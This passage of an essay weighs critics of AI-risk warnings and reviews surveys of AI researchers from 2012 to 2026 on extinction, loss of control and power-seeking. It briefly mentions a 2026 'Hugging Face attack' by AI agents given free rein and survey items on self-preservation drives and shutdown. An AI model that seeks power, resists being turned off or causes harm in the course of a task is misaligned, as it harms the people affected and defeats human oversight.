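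The summary is unfair to Hinton. He suspects that computers don't learn as the brain does, and the copying is routine engineering. Jordan's objection to the exponential growth is stronger. The copies can pool what they learn, but that doesn't mean improvement will keep accelerating, and Hinton hasn't explained why it would.

Jordan blamed the Hugging Face attack on bad engineering. He said OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them, whereas chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go. Russell, who makes the same complaint about the standard model of AI, would agree with much of that. But chemical plants are safer partly because governments force their owners to meet standards. Jordan dismissed the AI companies' calls for regulation as theatre, saying they want to control how they are regulated. That is a reason for governments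 to write the rules without the companies, and Jordan's comparison with chemistry suggests that rules are needed.

Benjamin Recht, a professor in Russell's department, criticises the field on different grounds. In a 2017 lecture, he and Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, because researchers had methods that worked but little understanding of why. A sceptic can argue that if nobody can explain today's systems, nobody has a theory from which to forecast superintelligence, so confident predictions of doom have no sound basis. But the same ignorance also undermines confident predictions of safety, and Bengio and Russell cite it as a reason for alarm.

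Recht has also accused the AI safety field of neglecting ordinary harms. He wrote a blog post called *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* in August 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His death supports Recht's side better than any general complaint about distraction, because protecting a suicidal teenager requires no theory of superintelligence. It also counts against LeCun's assumption that companies will find safe designs as they go, since OpenAI was already selling this product to hundreds of millions of people.

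Jordan and Recht are leading machine learning researchers in the same department as Russell, but they don't share his conclusion. Neither has moved towards it since 2023.

### Money and motives

Several critics think the warnings serve somebody's interests. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. He pointed to its links with Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers at AI companies suffered from paranoia, a charge that doesn't address whether their warnings about AI are correct.

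Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $5.6 million in 2016 to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and about $11.4 million more in 2021. It has also funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic, so some of the money behind the warnings comes from people with a stake in a company that builds AI.

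Russell published his opinion two years before the first grant, so the grants can't explain it. They are more likely to have influenced younger researchers. A doctoral student choosing between two topics will often pick the one with a fellowship, and twenty such students are enough to form a field. The number of people who research loss of control therefore partly reflects how much donors care about it, though this doesn't make any of their theorems wrong.

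Sceptics have interests too, often larger ones. LeCun worked for Meta when he argued in 2023 that AI was under control. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his own company, AMI Labs. The company is betting that world models will overtake language models, so LeCun gains if investors come to see language models as a dead end. LeCun, like Russell, held his opinion before the money came, so it would be inconsistent to excuse only one of them on that ground.

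The critics also disagree about what the companies gain by frightening people. Mitchell said in 2023 that it was "great marketing" to call a product powerful enough to destroy humanity. Jordan thinks it gives executives an excuse to offer shareholders when they miss their targets. LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Because observers can read the same behaviour so differently, the companies' motives are a poor guide to whether the warning is true.

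Jordan was harsher about employees who resign in protest, describing them as naive 25-year-olds, many of them from the humanities, who enjoy feeling virtuous and have already secured their stock options. That description doesn't fit Coxon, who trained models and whose resignation prompted the remark. Stock options can also be a reason not to speak out, because somebody who still holds shares in an AI company stands to lose money if a warning leads to strict regulation.

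Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues offered a more careful version of the suspicion in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They studied how the AI safety community forms and spreads its views, focusing on four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, get advice there about which jobs matter most, take a job funded by the same donors, and write papers that cite other members' forecasts. Members then carry the shared assumptions into companies, universities and government.

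Shared sources are a reason to discount agreement within the community. If ten researchers all took their estimate of extinction risk from the same forecast, they have only one independent estimate. This concern applies less to Hinton, whose own work on computer hardware helped change his mind, and hardly at all to Wiener, who wrote before the community existed.

Ahmed and her colleagues did not set out to test whether the community's beliefs are true, and a close-knit group can be right. Epidemiologists also train together, cite one another and depend on a few funders, but outsiders can catch their shared errors by comparing their predictions with the number of people who fall ill. AI safety has had fewer such checks, though experiments on cheating and goal misgeneralisation now provide some, and LeCun has added another by setting a 2028 deadline for his prediction about language models.

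## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2012 to 2026

The professors who warn about AI and those who call the warnings absurd all chose to speak up, so neither group shows what the rest of the field thinks. Several teams have surveyed researchers more widely, and their results seem to conflict. In one large survey, half of the researchers put the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable at 5% or more. In another, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

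### Early polls

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats his brief report on a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave almost no other details, so the poll shows little except that some people in the field took the idea seriously long before Russell or Hinton did.

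Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for existential catastrophe was 18%, but the four groups they invited gave very different answers.

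| Group | Invited | Answered | Average for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | About 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Two-thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so the 18% mainly reflects the views of people already interested in the question. The most-cited authors, the closest of the four groups to senior AI faculty, gave an average less than half as high. Some sceptics also refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

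In March 2016 Oren Etzioni had the AI researchers' association AAAI ask its fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 193 fellows, 80 answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni published the result under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

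Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and dreaded it would have looked unworried in Etzioni's figures. Russell and Dafoe were right, because the poll is good evidence that leading researchers expected a long wait but almost no evidence of whether they were afraid.

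The same year AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began to survey authors at leading machine learning conferences, most of whom had no special interest in AGI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the group's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. (Half of the respondents gave the median or more, and half gave the median or less.)

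In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, received 524 responses, and found a median of 2%. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that respondents had less-cited work and were more likely to be academics than those who didn't respond.

### The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors

In October 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 each to about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. All had recently published at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part. The survey asked everyone about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

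| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are roughly consistent, except in the third row. Researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI gave higher estimates than those asked about AI catastrophes of any kind, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. In surveys like this one, wording alone can account for the difference between an estimate of 5% and one of 10%.

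Forecasts of timing were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every job by 2116. These forecasts are 69 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same, since jobs consist of tasks.

Most respondents thought superhuman AI could turn out well or badly. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

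AI Impacts also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine will do what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 41% called this a "very important problem" and another 13% called it "among the most important problems in the field". Most thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Asked about safety research as a whole, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

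Respondents were less convinced that machines will seek power, as Russell argues with his coffee robot example. AI Impacts listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Fifty-five percent also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A respondent could consistently hold that view and want more safety research if they thought AI posed real dangers that the public misunderstands.

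### Objections to the 2023 survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had served on its sceptical 2009 panel, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

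This is a fair objection to the first row of the table. A researcher who sees a 60% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, would put the overall risk from them at 3%. But the assumption can't explain the result, because the other three questions didn't include it and their medians were just as high or higher.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and he wanted funding for researchers to assess each risk properly. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, she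 accepted that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, but argued that they are still useful because many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried.

The survey shows that concern about extinction is common among researchers, and Grace defends that modest conclusion well. Some headlines implied that the chance of extinction is 5%, which the survey doesn't show.

The low response rate is a separate problem. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. If half of them gave an answer of at least 5%, they make up 7.5% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how the other 85% would have answered, so the survey result represents the whole group only if those who answered resemble those who didn't.

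AI Impacts has some evidence that its respondents represent the researchers it invited. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who began answering finished, so few can have quit over the question about extinction. Most importantly, the median answer to that question was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that would not include activists who took the survey to register their alarm.

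That finding makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the result by answering in greater numbers. But it also means that people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave probabilities for it, so Dietterich could reasonably cite it to support his complaint.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that junior people are more likely to answer such emails. They may well be, but seniority made little difference to the estimates in 2023. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have given different answers.

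A last objection is that people handle small probabilities badly and may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replied that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%. Grace's reply seems right for most respondents, who work with probabilities every day.

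Karger's team also asked 88 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Superforecasters know less about AI, but AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, so it isn't obvious which group's estimate to trust more.

### Surveys that asked different questions

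Some surveys did not ask for probabilities. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. The participants made up about 5% of the 6,323 people the survey aimed to represent.

A 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, is the closest to a poll of AI faculty because it surveyed only computer science professors. Of the 216 who answered, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. The question measured their general mood, and the AI Impacts results show that many optimists also take the risk of extinction seriously.

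In 2025 a new AAAI panel published survey answers from 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. This opposition is the clearest evidence that David Krueger's support for an indefinite moratorium was not a common view among AI researchers, at least before 2026.

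For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at one large conference, and got 111 answers, two-thirds of them from academics.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
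| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

The percentages for concern and for overstatement add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They apparently thought researchers should pay attention to catastrophic risks and that other people exaggerate them. A newspaper could cite the first figure to show that experts are worried, or the second to show that they aren't.

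Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence (the general form of the coffee robot argument) or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks were overstated, so Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

The evidence that ignorance of the argument explains researchers' views is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field's own experiment is further evidence against this explanation. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, in some cases Russell's summary of his argument, and their views hardly changed. A short passage isn't a fair test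 of what months of study might do, but ignorance of the argument can't be the whole explanation.

Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI, about 8% of those they contacted, and grouped them by their answers on risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 21% saw high benefits and low risks. The scientists were more enthusiastic than the public. In a matching survey of the public, 21% fell into the first group and 4% into the second.

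### The London survey

The largest survey of AI researchers so far came from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to asking researchers for forecasts because they think this hides how uncertain and varied opinion is. They instead asked respondents to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words.

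The survey team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. In June and July 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment. Of those invited, 7.6% began the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3%, or 4,260 people, were in the final analysis. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The team read the 3,718 written answers and gave each up to three labels.

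| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the labelling, answered that the survey "suggests not", but she also wrote that the 3% figure gave an incomplete picture because more people had mentioned control or alignment.

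The figure understates concern about losing control. The labels for existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, but one answer could have had more than one of these labels, so the true share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Including two vaguer labels, "advanced AI" and "safety", would raise the maximum to 12.0%, more than any single label in the table.

This doesn't show that loss of control is the top concern, because the order of the table depends partly on how finely the team divided each subject. The researchers could combine other labels as well, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some answers about alignment also had nothing to do with extinction. For example, one person worried about making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it was aligned with people's interests.

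### Do the two surveys conflict?

In the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. In the London survey, at most 8.4% named a closely related worry first. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

If the two surveys described the same 100 researchers, about 50 would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, and at most 8 would name existential risk, control or disempowerment as their greatest worry. Even if all 8 were among the 50, about 42 would see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe but worry more about something else.

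The AI Impacts survey is direct evidence that many researchers think this way. Respondents rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked first, and 86% called it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh, behind inequality and bias among others. AI systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing people's role in decisions ranked tenth. If AI Impacts had published only that ranking, reporters could have written much the same story as they did about the London survey.

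A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more harm than anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who fully believed the 5% and ranked worries by expected deaths would name extinction first. Most researchers don't, perhaps because they hold the estimate loosely, think the danger is distant, or had disempowerment in mind instead of death. People also rarely rank their worries this way. Still, the London result is a reason to doubt that researchers who write "5%" are as worried as Hinton or Bengio.

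In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The belief that AGI is inevitable is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that researchers regard AI as a normal technology. Many of them seem to expect something extraordinary but worry for now about how people use existing AI.

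Grace criticised the London team's methods, comparing its 4% response rate with her own 15%. That comparison is unfair, because her figure counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% counts only people in the final analysis. By her definition, the London rate was about 7.6%, still only half of hers. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Their sample also covers a wider population, including scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. These people may know less about the most advanced models than researchers who publish at the top conferences.

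### Newer polls

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which the same people answer several times and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that if companies and governments carry on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With realistic precautions, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and concentration of power.

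The threshold here was much lower than in the AI Impacts surveys, which helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, so one very bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody.

Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast how fast AI will improve. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and independently develop new cancer cures. A reader objected that the summary misdescribed what the experts had estimated, and the organisers later reworded it. Under both wordings, the forecast is about AI's capabilities, and an expert could expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster.

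People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates of the danger than AI researchers do. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the next 100 years, their median answer was 5%.

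The fivefold gap is mostly unsurprising, since people who think the risk is small seldom devote their careers to it. The questions also differed, in that the summit's didn't mention AI and so included other causes, such as nuclear war. Some attendees put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. The answers show what a group of specialists believes, but they would be seriously misleading as an estimate of opinion in the whole field.

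Surveying a different audience can produce even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range, well above that of the safety leaders. Afterwards, it was in the 60–80% range. Most attendees weren't AI researchers, and they had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk.

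The newest survey of researchers suggests growing support for slowing AI down. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable models.

In 2023 AI Impacts had asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower speed, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 39% chose a faster one. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change would affect every project equally, so fear of falling behind a competitor doesn't explain why so few wanted to slow down. The increase to more than half may reflect a real change of mind, but the later question also offered stopping as an option, and the two groups of researchers may have differed.

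### How typical are the outspoken professors?

Russell, Bengio and Hinton's view that the danger deserves serious research is close to the middle of opinion in their field. Just over half of the AI Impacts respondents rated Russell's central problem at least very important, and most wanted more work on safety. Colleagues who call the subject science fiction seem to be a minority, though possibly a large one, since 43% of Field's respondents thought the risks were overstated.

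The professors' estimates of the danger are less typical. Hinton's private figure of over 50% and David Duvenaud's of 70 to 80% are at least ten times the 2023 median, although Duvenaud's definition of doom is broader. Hinton usually gives 10 to 20% in public, which is much less unusual, since between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. LeCun is an outlier in the other direction, having dismissed the threat altogether in the same year that 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

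Hinton and Bengio's change of mind was also unusual. Like them, most researchers evidently came to expect faster progress, but they did not become more afraid. AI Impacts surveyed the field shortly before the release of ChatGPT and again about a year after it. Between the two surveys, researchers moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%.

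The outspoken professors differ from other AI researchers most in how much the danger matters to them. Bengio has reorganised his working life around it, while most of his colleagues name something else when asked for their greatest worry. It would be misleading to call him either a spokesman for AI researchers or a crank.

None of these surveys can show how many AI professors at MIT, Berkeley or Cambridge agree with their outspoken colleagues. The samples mix professors with students and company staff, and no team has published results for individual universities. The poll of 216 computer science professors had no question about extinction.

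### What surveys from before 2026 can't show

Researchers answered the largest surveys in 2023 and 2024, when AI was much weaker. Even the February 2026 poll of safety leaders came before the Hugging Face attack and the public warnings from company staff.

In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. By late 2026 AI systems had solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The respondents badly misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI, which is a reason to distrust their forecasts of other abilities, including those that would make AI hard to control.

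Researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release, despite faster progress, so the same researchers are not necessarily more worried now. The events of 2026 might have had a different effect, because this time some systems had caused harm outside a laboratory. AI Impacts could test this by repeating its 2023 questions. It ran another survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025, and those answers would also predate the events of 2026.
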